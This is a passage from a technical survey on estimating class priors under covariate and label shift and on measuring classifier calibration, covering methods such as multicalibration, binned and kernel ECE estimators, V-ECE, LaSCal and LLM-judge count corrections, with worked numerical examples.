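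If the true ratio is in $C$, averaging over the target gives an error of at most $\alpha$. If the true ratio differs from the closest member of $C$ by $\delta$ on average, the error is at most $\alpha + \delta$, because the residual is at most 1 in absolute value.

Multicalibration is stricter than multiaccuracy because it requires the residual to average to nearly zero even after multiplication by both $c(x)$ and a function of the prediction, so the classifier must be calibrated within each weighted subpopulation. When the true ratio is in the family, multiaccuracy makes the classifier approximately mean calibrated on the target, which is enough to estimate the priors. Multicalibration makes it approximately calibrated there. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a general version of this transfer.

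Multicalibration comes from research on algorithmic fairness, which aims to avoid biased predictions for minority groups. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) noticed that the same property protects estimates in new populations. Their theorem uses a weaker condition, multiaccuracy, although they call it multicalibration. *HappyMap* (2023) also notes that multiaccuracy is enough.

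In propensity score reweighting, an analyst estimates the density ratio for each new target and uses it to reweight the source labels. A multiaccurate classifier's error exceeds that of reweighting by at most $\alpha$ plus the misfit of the family, and the same classifier works for many targets.

Their algorithm, MCBoost, starts from an existing classifier and uses regression to search for a function $c$ that violates the condition. It uses that function to correct the predictions and repeats until it finds no more violations. In the two-group example, regressing on group membership would find the residuals of −0.20 and 0.20, and the corrections would move the predictions to 10% and 50%.

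Kim and colleagues tested this on 15-year mortality in two US health surveys. The source had 20,050 adults, of whom 27.7% died, and the target had 19,738, of whom 17.6% died after weighting. The source had sampled older people and ethnic minorities more heavily. The table shows by how many percentage points each method overestimated mortality in the target:

| Target group | True mortality (%) | Source rate | Reweighting | Random forest | Forest with MCBoost |
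|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| White | 18.7 | 18.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Hispanic | 10.2 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 or over | 86.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

MCBoost reduced the forest's error in 11 of the 12 subgroups, every subgroup except people aged 75 or over. It also beat a stronger form of reweighting, fitted separately to each subgroup, in seven subgroups. For the youngest adults, however, MCBoost's error was still almost as large as the true rate.

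In a second experiment, the error depended on the choice of family. Kim and colleagues estimated voter turnout from 31,319 online interviews and made the shift artificially extreme. The error stayed low when they used ridge regression to search for violations. When they used decision trees, it stayed low for shifts that followed a decision tree but became considerable for shifts that followed a logistic curve.

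All of this assumes covariate shift. Multicalibration on the source can't help under label shift, because averaging the classifier's predictions over the target data gives a biased estimate of the class priors even when those predictions are the true source posterior.

### The same data, two different answers

In the earlier example of two groups of patients, the classifier outputs the true source probabilities of 10% and 50%. If the second group grows from 50% of the source to 70% of the target under covariate shift, illness is as common within each group as before, so the target prior is 38%.

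If it is a label shift, what stays fixed is the make-up of the ill and of the healthy. In the source, the second group accounts for 83.3% of the ill and 35.7% of the healthy. For it to make up 70% of the target, the share of ill patients must be

$$\frac{0.700-0.357}{0.833-0.357} = 0.72.$$

Confusion-matrix estimation and maximum likelihood both return this figure, and averaging returns 38%. Each is exactly right under its own assumption:

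| Second group's share of the target | Prior under covariate shift | Prior under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 38% | 72% |
| 80% | 42% | 93% |
| 90% | 46% | None fits |

The last row can't be the result of label shift, because the second group would make up only 83% of the target even if every patient there were ill. But the target inputs can't rule out covariate shift, because each input's class probabilities could have stayed the same however the mixture of inputs changed. Tasche says that data alone cannot distinguish the two shifts. This is true of unlabelled data whenever the target inputs look like some mixture of the source classes.

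The choice matters more when the classifier separates the classes poorly. For a calibrated two-class classifier, averaging moves the estimate away from the source prior by $R$ times as much as soft confusion-matrix estimation does, where $R$ is the fraction from the first section. Here $R$ is 0.19, so averaging gives a rise of 8 points and soft confusion-matrix estimation gives a rise of 42. If the classifier separates the classes almost perfectly, $R$ is close to 1 and the two estimates nearly agree. With a weak classifier, assuming the wrong kind of shift can cause far more error than miscalibration.

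### Shifts that mix both

Covariates and labels can shift at the same time in real populations. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, point out that the problem cannot be solved without further assumptions, because the target inputs could look exactly like the source inputs while having completely different labels.

Factorizable joint shift, one attempt to cover both covariate shift and label shift, assumes only that $p_t(x,y)/p_s(x,y)$ is a function of the input times a function of the class. Tasche shows that with two classes, this assumption is too weak to rule out any target prior. In the two-group example, it allows the odds of illness to change by any factor, provided the factor is the same in both groups. If the second group makes up 70% of the target population, the unlabelled data fit equally well with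 a factor of 1 (covariate shift), which gives a prevalence of 38%, a factor of 2, which gives 52%, and a factor of 6 (label shift), which gives 72%.

Maximum likelihood needs only a weaker assumption than pure label shift. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) describes an "invariant density ratio" shift, in which the distribution of inputs within each class may change as long as the ratio between the class densities stays the same at every input. The Bayes update with the true weights then still gives the correct target probabilities, so the true priors still maximise the likelihood if the classifier outputs the true posterior.

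However, error rates can change under this kind of shift. Suppose class 0 makes up 80% of the target in the running example, and every input between −1 and 1 disappears, leaving only the clear cases. Maximum likelihood with the true posterior still returns 0.80. But the sign classifier is now right for 95.6% of each class instead of 84.1%, so the old confusion matrix gives 0.90. Maximum likelihood with the calibrated sign classifier also gives 0.90, so canonical calibration, which was enough under label shift, is not enough here.

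#### Correcting within strata

Chen and colleagues propose sparse joint shift, in which the distribution of the classes and a few features may shift jointly, but the distribution of the other features, given the class and those few features, stays the same. For example, a medical test's error rates may differ by age but stay the same within each age group, so the overall error rates change whenever the age distribution does.

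Tasche derives an estimator for this case. It divides both samples into strata, applies the confusion-matrix method within each one, and combines the results according to the strata's shares of the target. Suppose a test has these properties:

| | Ill patients detected | Healthy patients wrongly flagged | Ill in the source | Ill in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
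| Old | 90% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

If the source is half young and the target is 90% young, the true target prior is 22%. The test flags 16% of the young and 54% of the old in the target, and correcting each figure separately gives the right answer. The ordinary confusion matrix, measured on the whole source, gives an estimate of 6%. Its false positive rate is too high for the target because half of the source is old.

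Tasche also suggests using this estimator to check for label shift. Under label shift, every way of dividing the data should give the same prior apart from sampling error, so a clear disagreement is evidence against label shift. Agreement is much weaker evidence for label shift, since the relevant feature may be missing from the data. Finer strata also leave fewer labelled examples for measuring each set of error rates. Tasche considers the choice of strata an open problem when theory doesn't suggest them.

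Maximum likelihood can work within strata too, since each stratum undergoes its own label shift. But the classifier must then be canonically calibrated within every stratum, and calibration on the whole source doesn't guarantee that. This requirement is multicalibration, with the strata as the subpopulations.

When the relevant attribute is known for the source but not for the target, stratifying is impossible. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) instead treats each combination of class and attribute as a separate class and runs EM. This requires a classifier that predicts the combinations. Because there may be too many combinations for plain maximum likelihood to be reliable, the paper adds a prior distribution over their shares.

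### Three equivalent problems

Moreo connects prior estimation to two other tasks that also lack target labels: calibrating a classifier on the target and predicting its accuracy there. He proves for two classes that a perfect solution to any one of the three gives perfect solutions to the others. The main steps are:

- Averaging probabilities that are calibrated on the target gives the prior.
- A perfect prior estimator can calibrate a classifier. One groups the target inputs by score, estimates the prior within each group, and uses that as the group's probability.
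- A perfect calibrator can predict accuracy. One calibrates separately among the inputs with each predicted label, then averages the probability that the label is right.
- A perfect accuracy predictor gives the prior. Among inputs predicted positive, the accuracy is the share that really are positive. Among those predicted negative, that share is one minus the accuracy.

As an example of the last step, when class 0 makes up 80% of the target, the sign classifier predicts class 0 for 70.5% of inputs. It is right for 95.5% of those inputs and 57.0% of the rest, so 43.0% of the inputs it predicts as class 1 belong to class 0. The prior of class 0 is therefore $0.705 \times 0.955 + 0.295 \times 0.430 = 0.80$.

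The proofs assume an oracle that is right on any set of target inputs, which hides most of the difficulty. A perfect prior estimator applied to a single patient would return 100% or 0%, which is that patient's label. The oracle therefore provides everything the other two tasks could require. It also accounts for the kind of shift that has occurred, which may be impossible to determine from the data, as the two-group example shows.

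An ordinary estimator can be accurate on the whole target but useless on the subsets that the proofs rely on. Label shift still holds within a group of inputs that share a score, but the classifier gives them all the same output, so its confusion matrix for the group is singular. When Moreo turned prior estimators into calibrators, he used five wide bins instead of exact scores.

### How the estimators perform under each shift

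Moreo tested the resulting methods under both shifts. For label shift, he used ten tabular datasets and four types of classifier. For each combination, he drew 100 test samples of 250 examples, with the share of positives chosen at random between 0% and 100%. The table gives the average rank among 13 methods and, for naive Bayes, the classifier he considers the worst calibrated, the mean absolute error of the estimated prior across the ten datasets:

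| Method | Average rank, all classifiers | Error with naive Bayes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| KDEy | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Soft confusion matrix | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Maximum likelihood with BCTS | 4.6 | 14.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 4.9 | 15.0 |
| Averaging after LasCal | 8.1 | 17.8 |
| Counting | 9.0 | 19.7 |
| Averaging after TransCal | 9.7 | 20.4 |

The naive Bayes results fit the theory. The two methods that don't need calibration had much smaller errors than maximum likelihood, and BCTS barely helped. On three datasets, maximum likelihood and counting had the same error to three decimal places, with or without BCTS, as happens when a classifier's probabilities are almost all 0 or 1.

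LasCal shows that the equivalence guarantees little for imperfect methods. It recalibrates a classifier for a target distribution under label shift, and Moreo found that it calibrated naive Bayes especially well. Yet averaging the recalibrated probabilities estimated the priors only slightly better than counting predicted labels did.

To test covariate shift, Moreo trained three language models to classify reviews from one of three websites as positive or negative, then gradually replaced the test reviews with reviews from another site. The ranking of methods almost reversed. Averaging beat the soft confusion matrix, maximum likelihood and KDEy, and counting tended to beat them too. Averaging after TransCal, a recalibration method designed for covariate shift, did best.

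But this second experiment is a weak test of prior estimation because all three review datasets are half positive. The true share of positive reviews stayed near 50%, so always estimating 50% would have been off by only about 2.5 points, due to sampling variation in 250 reviews. The best method's error in each setting was mostly between 1.5 and 4 points. TransCal may have won partly by pulling its average prediction towards 50%, which would also explain why it came last under label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that the covariate shifts most relevant to prior estimation are those that also change the priors, and that researchers have studied them too little.

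Moreo concludes from the reversed rankings that users need to be fairly sure which shift they face before choosing a method. One method, Difference of Confidence (DoC), did reasonably well under both shifts. It was originally designed to predict accuracy, and it learns from simulated samples how a change in average confidence relates to a change in accuracy. But for the label shift tests, Moreo trained it on samples with deliberately varied class priors, so its success there also depended on knowing the kind of shift in advance.

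## How is calibration measured from a finite sample?

The calibration error in the earlier bounds compares predicted probabilities with the exact class frequencies among inputs that receive the same prediction. Nobody can observe those frequencies directly, and a labelled sample usually contains only one example per prediction because most classifiers rarely give two inputs the same probability. Practical measures therefore pool nearby predictions or compare the classifier with a recalibrated version of itself.

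### Binned calibration error

With two classes, let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability of class 1, and let $Y$ be 1 or 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|P(Y=1 \mid f(x)) - f(x)\big|.$$

The usual estimate sorts $n$ labelled examples into bins by their predictions. If bin $b$ has $n_b$ examples, an average prediction of $\bar f_b$ and a share $\bar y_b$ in class 1, the estimate is

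$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar y_b - \bar f_b\big|.$$

Suppose that 200 patients fall into three bins:

| Range of predictions | Patients | Average prediction | Share ill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The estimate is $0.5 \times 0.03 + 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.05$.

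*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) names two sources of error in this estimate, sampling and binning. Sampling error pushes the estimate up because the absolute value makes every chance deviation positive. In a perfectly calibrated bin of 100 cases with a predicted probability of 0.8, the observed share has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100} = 0.04$. A normal variable is on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so the expected gap is about 0.03, although the true gap is zero. By the same calculation, a perfectly calibrated classifier would score about 0.036 on the 200 patients, so most of the 0.05 could be sampling error.

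More bins make this worse, because each one holds fewer examples. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) derive the bias for squared gaps in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. For a calibrated classifier whose predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared calibration error with $K$ equal-width bins and $n$ examples is about $K/(6n)$. With 15 bins and 1,000 examples that is 0.0025, as if the predictions were typically off by five percentage points.

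Binning has the opposite effect because errors within a bin can cancel. If half of a bin's examples have a prediction of 0.72 and a true frequency of 0.82, and the other half have a prediction of 0.78 and a true frequency of 0.68, the average prediction and the average frequency are both 0.75. The measured error is zero, but every prediction in the bin is off by 0.10. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data binning can lower the measured error but not raise it. They also show that for any choice of bins there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. On an ImageNet classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins gave an error at least twice as large.

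No estimator avoids this problem without assumptions. Suppose every prediction is close to 0.5 and no two are identical. In one population, each label is a fair coin toss, so the classifier is almost perfectly calibrated. In another, each prediction value always has the same label, but the labels vary so erratically from one value to the next that they look like coin tosses. The squared calibration error is about 0 in the first population and 0.25 in the second, but we can't tell them apart from a sample without repeated predictions. Chatterjee and Barber give the formal result, which implies that any estimator's average is off by at least 0.125 for some population, however large the sample. We therefore have to assume that the true frequency doesn't vary too erratically as the prediction changes. The sign classifier from the running example doesn't need this assumption, because it has only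 two outputs.

### Reducing the bias

Neural networks often give many predictions near 0 or 1, which leaves some equal-width bins almost empty. Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of examples, so no bin's calibration gap is estimated from just a few cases. But these bins are wide where predictions are sparse, and wide bins can hide more miscalibration.

Sampling bias is easier to remove when the gaps are squared. The corrected estimate, which meteorologists published in 2012, is

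$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar y_b - \bar f_b)^2 - \frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

In the calibrated bin of 100 cases, the squared gap and the term we subtract both average 0.0016. For the 200 patients, the correction reduces the squared error from 0.0032 to 0.0006, or from 5.7 to 2.4 percentage points after taking the square root. Kumar and colleagues prove that the corrected method also needs less data. To estimate a binned classifier's squared error to within half its value, the uncorrected method needs a sample roughly proportional to the number of bins, while the corrected one needs a sample proportional to the square root of that number.

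*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a similar correction for absolute gaps, which simulates the sampling noise in each bin and subtracts the average excess. Both corrected estimates can be slightly negative, and both miss errors that cancel within a bin.

When all the predictions in a bin are equal, we can also write the corrected squared estimate as the average of $r_i r_j$ over all pairs of different examples in the bin, where $r_i = Y_i - f(x_i)$ is the residual of example $i$. The label noise in two different examples is independent, so $r_i r_j$ averages to the product of their true gaps. The uncorrected version also multiplies each residual by itself, which adds noise that is always positive.

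Chatterjee and Barber take this idea to its limit. They sort the examples by prediction and multiply each residual only by the next one:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{rankECE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} r_{(i)}\,r_{(i+1)}.$$

This estimate needs no choice of bins. Its average never exceeds the true squared error and falls short by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total amount by which the true gap rises and falls as the prediction goes from 0 to 1. For four sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, it came closer to the reference value than binned estimates did. However, those binned estimates were uncorrected, and the reference value was a corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

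### Tests and confidence intervals

A calibration test checks whether the data are compatible with perfect calibration. If the classifier is calibrated, each label is 1 with the predicted probability, so we can draw artificial labels from the predictions many times, recompute any calibration measure, and see how often it exceeds the observed value. Classical tests, such as the Hosmer–Lemeshow test from 1980, use a formula instead. Hosmer–Lemeshow divides each bin's squared gap by its expected variance and sums the results. For the 200 patients the total is 3.8. A calibrated classifier would produce a larger total about 29% of the time, so an ECE of 0.05 is no evidence of miscalibration here.

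The best test depends on the kind of error one expects. Suppose that 1,000 predictions are all close to 0.8 and the true frequency is lower by the same amount everywhere. With a 5% false alarm rate, we can calculate how large this gap must be for each test to detect it about half the time:

| Test | Detectable gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Compare the overall averages | 2.5 |
| Corrected squared error, ten equal-mass bins | 4 |
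| rankECE | 9 |

Comparing averages would miss any errors that cancel. With enough data, rankECE would detect every kind of miscalibration, but its fine resolution gives it less power to detect simple errors.

Confidence intervals for calibration error are hard to build because the corrected estimate's random error shrinks faster with sample size when the classifier is calibrated than when it isn't. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) shows this and gives intervals that allow for both cases. The bootstrap, a common way to get error bars by resampling the data, doesn't allow for the difference. In simulations with 100 examples, bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have when the calibration error was small. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated calibration error was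 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, but the new interval ran from 0 to 8.3%.

These intervals assume that the true gap changes smoothly with the prediction. With several classes, their coverage guarantee applies to at most the three largest probabilities. Sun and colleagues' definition sorts the probabilities by size and doesn't record which class each belongs to, so it misses errors that cancel between classes, just as confidence calibration does. Even with all the probabilities, it is therefore weaker than full calibration, although Sun and colleagues say the two are equivalent.

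### Several classes

In most papers on neural networks, ECE compares the confidence in the predicted class with accuracy, so it measures only confidence calibration. In the running example, the sign classifier therefore has an ECE of zero on the target distribution, although its two probabilities are off by 11 and 27 percentage points.

The class-wise version computes a binned error for each class separately and averages over the $k$ classes:

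$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\sum_b \frac{n_{bc}}{n}\,\big|\bar y_{bc} - \bar f_{bc}\big|.$$

This average becomes small when there are many classes. The predicted probabilities for an input sum to one, and so do the true frequencies, so the gaps across all $k$ classes add up to at most 2 and their average can't exceed $2/k$. For example, a classifier for 100 equally common classes that is always certain and always wrong has a confidence error of 1, the worst possible, but a class-wise error of only 0.02.

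Adding up the class errors instead of averaging them fixes the scale, but the bins are still too coarse. The lowest of 15 equal-width bins covers probabilities from 0 to 0.067, which may include nearly all the predictions for a typical class, so a prediction of 0.001 is pooled with one of 0.05. With equal-mass bins, the highest bin contains the top 6.7% of inputs, but each class makes up only 1%, so the bin mixes confident predictions with many that are close to zero. Small absolute gaps matter for prior estimation because the class weights are ratios. For a class with a prior of 1%, an error of half a percentage point is a relative error of 50%.

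### Why canonical calibration error is so hard to estimate

Canonical calibration requires comparing whole vectors of probabilities, and the number of possible vectors grows quickly with the number of classes. If we round each probability to a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 possible vectors for three classes, 92,378 for ten and about 43 trillion for 100.

Better methods can't avoid this in general. Gopalan and colleagues prove their exponential lower bound with a version of the coin-toss argument. They construct two populations from an exponentially large set of prediction vectors that are all far apart. In one, the labels for each vector follow its probabilities, so the classifier is calibrated. In the other, each vector has one fixed label, drawn once from those probabilities. Samples from the two populations can't be told apart until some vector appears twice. As in the birthday problem,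 the number of examples needed for this is about the square root of the number of vectors.

Assuming that frequencies change smoothly would rule out the second population when there are two classes, but not when there are many, because the vectors are then too far apart for the frequency at one to limit the frequency at another. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) instead weakens the definition of error, proposing a measure between one that needs exponentially many examples and one that needs polynomially many.

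**Kernel tests.** The kernel calibration error, which David Widmann and colleagues introduced in 2019, extends the products of residuals to whole vectors. It averages

$$\kappa\big(f(x_i), f(x_j)\big)\; r_i^\top r_j$$

over all pairs of different examples, where $r_i$ is now the vector of residuals and the kernel $\kappa$ gives more weight to pairs with similar predictions. Bins are the special case where $\kappa$ is 1 within a bin and 0 otherwise. The estimate has no sampling bias for any number of classes, which makes it suitable for tests. But it isn't an average gap in percentage points, and its size depends on the kernel. A wide kernel can miss errors that vary quickly. With a narrow one and many classes, hardly any pairs are close enough to count, so the test has little power.

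**Density estimators.** To estimate the canonical error itself, Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, replace bins with a weighted average of labels. For each example, the estimated class frequencies are

$$\hat C(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} \kappa\big(f(x_j), f(x_i)\big)\,Y_i}{\sum_{i \ne j} \kappa\big(f(x_j), f(x_i)\big)},$$

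where $Y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the true class. The average distance between $\hat C(x_j)$ and $f(x_j)$ is the estimated error. They use a Dirichlet kernel, which suits vectors that sum to one, and report that the estimate converges at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. Given the lower bound, that rate must hide a constant that can become enormous as the number of classes grows.

The result also depends on the bandwidth, which sets how far the kernel reaches. If it is too small, $\hat C$ follows individual labels and the estimated error is too high. If it is too large, real calibration errors average out. *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification* (2024) notes that the best kernel and settings for a finite sample are unclear, and *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) treats a good bandwidth as necessary for a meaningful estimate.

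### Smooth calibration error

ECE can also jump when predictions barely change. Suppose half of a population belongs to class 1. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for everyone has an ECE of zero, but one that outputs 0.501 for members of class 1 and 0.499 for everyone else has an ECE of 0.499.

Smooth calibration error avoids this by allowing only test functions that change slowly:

$$\mathrm{smCE} = \sup_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(f(x))\,(Y - f(x))\big],$$

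where $\phi$ stays between −1 and 1 and changes by no more than the prediction does. In the example, $\phi$ can differ by at most 0.002 between the two outputs, so the smooth error is about 0.0005. If the true frequency is itself a smooth function of the prediction, a small smooth error implies a small ECE. But a bound in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) involves the square root of the smooth error, so the guarantee is loose. If the frequency never changes faster than the prediction, a smooth error of 0.001 guarantees only that ECE is below about 0.22.

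Smooth calibration error is practical to estimate with two classes, but Gopalan and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to test whether it is zero grows exponentially with the number of classes. Their weaker version, projected smooth calibration, needs only polynomially many examples, but the exponent grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$ for a tolerance of $\alpha$.

A small smooth calibration error also does not guarantee an accurate maximum likelihood estimate, because the estimate depends on small differences between predictions, which smooth calibration error is designed to be insensitive to. If class 1 makes up 80% of the target, the classifier with outputs of 0.501 and 0.499 gives the higher output to 80% of inputs. If its probabilities were correct, no prior could make that output so common, so the maximum likelihood estimate is 100%.

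### Measuring what recalibration would gain

One can also measure calibration error by how much the best possible recalibration would reduce a classifier's loss. This works with a proper loss, such as squared error or log loss, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

Suppose the sign classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.95 but is right 84.1% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.146. Changing 0.95 to 0.841 lowers the error to 0.134, and the difference of 0.012 is the squared calibration error, $(0.95-0.841)^2$. In practice, we fit a recalibration map, which replaces the classifier's probabilities with corrected ones, on some of the labelled data and measure the improvement on the rest. An imperfect map reduces the error less than the best map would, so on average the estimate can't exceed the true calibration error.

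Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, extend this to absolute gaps, which no single proper loss can measure. If $g$ is the recalibrated prediction, their estimate is the average over held-out examples of

$$\sum_c \mathrm{sign}\big(g_c(x) - f_c(x)\big)\,\big(Y_c - f_c(x)\big).$$

Only the direction of each correction affects the average. In the example, a map that changes 0.95 to 0.90 gives the same average for the predicted class, 0.109, as one that changes it to 0.841. Binned ECE uses the same formula, but the labels that determine each bin's sign are also the labels it averages, which biases it upward.

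V-ECE fits temperature scaling followed by boosted decision trees, and uses five-fold cross-validation so that every example is held out once. It was tested against known answers by taking real classifiers for tabular data, fitting a separate model of how the class frequencies depend on the predictions, and drawing new labels from that model. The test samples had between 915 and 10,177 examples.

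With 3 to 26 classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators, and the density estimator overestimated the error 99% of the time. With two classes the differences were smaller. For absolute gaps, V-ECE was no more accurate than ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins.

V-ECE usually underestimated the error. Its median estimate was 72% of the true value for absolute gaps with several classes, and only 30% for squared gaps. A low estimate may mean that the classifier is well calibrated or that the map did not capture the errors. For example, temperature scaling leaves the three-group classifier from earlier sections unchanged, so an estimate based on it alone would be zero.

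The same approach works better for measuring how much a particular recalibration has helped. Temperature scaling and BCTS are invertible, so the same inputs share a prediction before and after recalibration, and the class frequencies in each group stay the same. Any change in log loss is therefore entirely a change in canonical calibration error, measured in the units of that loss. We can estimate this change with a simple average over held-out data, however many classes there are. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) builds on this fact and finds that common measures, including ECE, can be highly misleading about such improvements. But the change in loss doesn't show how much miscalibration remains.

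### Calibration on the target without labels

All of these methods need labels from the population where we want to measure calibration. Under label shift, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal* (2024), estimate class-wise calibration error on the target using labelled source data and unlabelled target data. For class $c$ and bin $b$, let $s_{bc}$ be the share of source examples that fall in the bin and belong to the class, and let $t_b$ be the share of target inputs in the bin. The estimated class frequency in that bin of the target is

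$$\hat P_t(y=c \mid b) = \frac{\hat w_c\,s_{bc}}{t_b}.$$

The numerator is valid under label shift because members of a class fall in a given bin at the same rate in both populations. In the running example, 42.1% of the source has a positive sign and belongs to class 0, the class weight is 1.6, and 70.5% of the target has a positive sign. The estimated frequency is therefore $1.6 \times 0.421/0.705 = 0.955$, which is correct. The output is 0.841, so the gap is 11 points, and calculating it requires no target labels.

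Errors in the weights cause errors in the calibration estimate. When the sign classifier reports a confidence of 0.95, maximum likelihood estimates a prior of 0.73 instead of 0.80, which implies a weight of 1.45 and an estimated frequency of 0.87. The output of 0.95 would then appear eight points too high, even though it is almost exactly right for the target.

Popordanoska and colleagues mostly take their weights from RLLS, the regularised confusion-matrix method, which worked best in their comparison and doesn't need calibrated probabilities. In an earlier version of the paper, using the true weights improved the estimates. On images of lymph node tissue, they varied the size of both samples from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The estimates were least accurate at 1,000, where they were too high. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest that about 4,000 examples are enough. The estimates also became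 more variable as the shift grew.

The formula can't help find the weights, however. If we average the estimated frequencies over the target, the bin shares cancel:

$$\sum_b t_b\,\frac{\hat w_c\,s_{bc}}{t_b} = \hat w_c \sum_b s_{bc} = \hat w_c\,p_s(c).$$

The result is the target prior implied by the weights we started with, whether or not those weights were right. We could instead look for weights that make the estimated frequencies in each bin sum to one, but for the sign classifier this is the confusion-matrix equation again. Once we have reliable weights from another method, we can use the estimate to judge a classifier's probabilities on the target.

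LaSCal also uses the estimate to recalibrate a classifier, choosing the temperature that minimises the estimated error on the target. On a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes in the source and equal sizes in the target, this reduced the summed class-wise error to 5.9 on the paper's scale, compared with 26.4 for EM with BCTS. But the chosen temperature was considerably higher than with other methods, and Popordanoska and colleagues suspect the optimisation was responsible. The measure itself may also have contributed, because a very high temperature pushes all 100 probabilities towards 1%, which is also each class's share of the target, and 15 equal-mass bins can hide much of the error this causes for confident predictions.

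## Are current neural classifiers calibrated well enough, and how can one check?

Most published calibration results for current networks measure only confidence calibration, which guarantees little about the accuracy of estimated priors. They do show whether networks tend to be overconfident or underconfident, and that tendency has changed since 2017.

### Image classifiers

In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the image networks of the time, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were systematically overconfident. Later papers often repeat this as a fact about neural networks in general. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The older designs (ResNet, ViT and Swin) were typically overconfident, as expected. But ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which date from 2021 and 2022 and had more extensive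 pretraining, were underconfident. The study gives these figures for one network of each kind:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| ViT | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

The more accurate network was worse calibrated, but a single temperature removed most of its error.

To get a rough sense of how such gaps affect estimated priors, we can apply them to the sign classifier from the running example. With a true prior of 0.80, the estimate is 0.91 if the classifier's confidence is 9.4 points too low, 0.77 if 3.8 points too high, and 0.81 if 1.6 points too low. We can't do this calculation for the real networks, because an ECE based on confidence doesn't show which classes the errors affect.

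The ImageNet results also transferred poorly to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the designs on four medical datasets, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. Recalibration helped on skin images about as much as it had on ordinary photographs, but less on the other three. Anyone with a fine-tuned classifier therefore has to measure its calibration on their own data.

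### Language models

Some researchers ask language models to state their confidence in words, and *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested this on models that take both images and text. Most of the instruction-tuned and text-reasoning models had an ECE above 0.25 in most settings and were systematically overconfident, so the 2017 finding still held for them. Models trained to reason about images were better calibrated. The models tested were of the GPT-4.1 generation, so the exact figures are dated.

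A stated confidence gives only the probability of the chosen answer. With more than two classes, maximum likelihood also requires the probability of each of the other classes. Iqbal and colleagues' comparison of average predictions with true class shares, described earlier, is more relevant to class priors.

Language-model judges often return only a label, and researchers usually report how well those labels agree with human ones. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which used language models to label posts about homelessness, warns that agreement scores can hide errors in prevalence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts belong to a category. One judge flags 100 posts, 80 of them correctly, and another flags 150, including all 100 true cases. Both have an F1 score of 0.80, but the first gives a prevalence of 10% and the second gives 15%.

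### Correcting a judge's count

Several corrections exist, and they assume different things about the target. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulates a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Suppose that half of the answers in the labelled sample are correct, but only 20% in the target. The judge then accepts 42% of the target answers, and the corrections give:

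| Method | What must be the same in both samples | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | Nothing, but the judge's errors must cancel | 42% |
| Adding the judge's average error (used in prediction-powered inference) | The average error | 32% |
| Applying the share of accepted and of rejected answers that are correct | What each judgement implies about the answer | 39% |
| Inverting the error rates | The error rates within each class | 20% |

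Only the last method still works when class priors change. It is the two-class version of hard confusion-matrix estimation, and epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also describes it for language-model judges.

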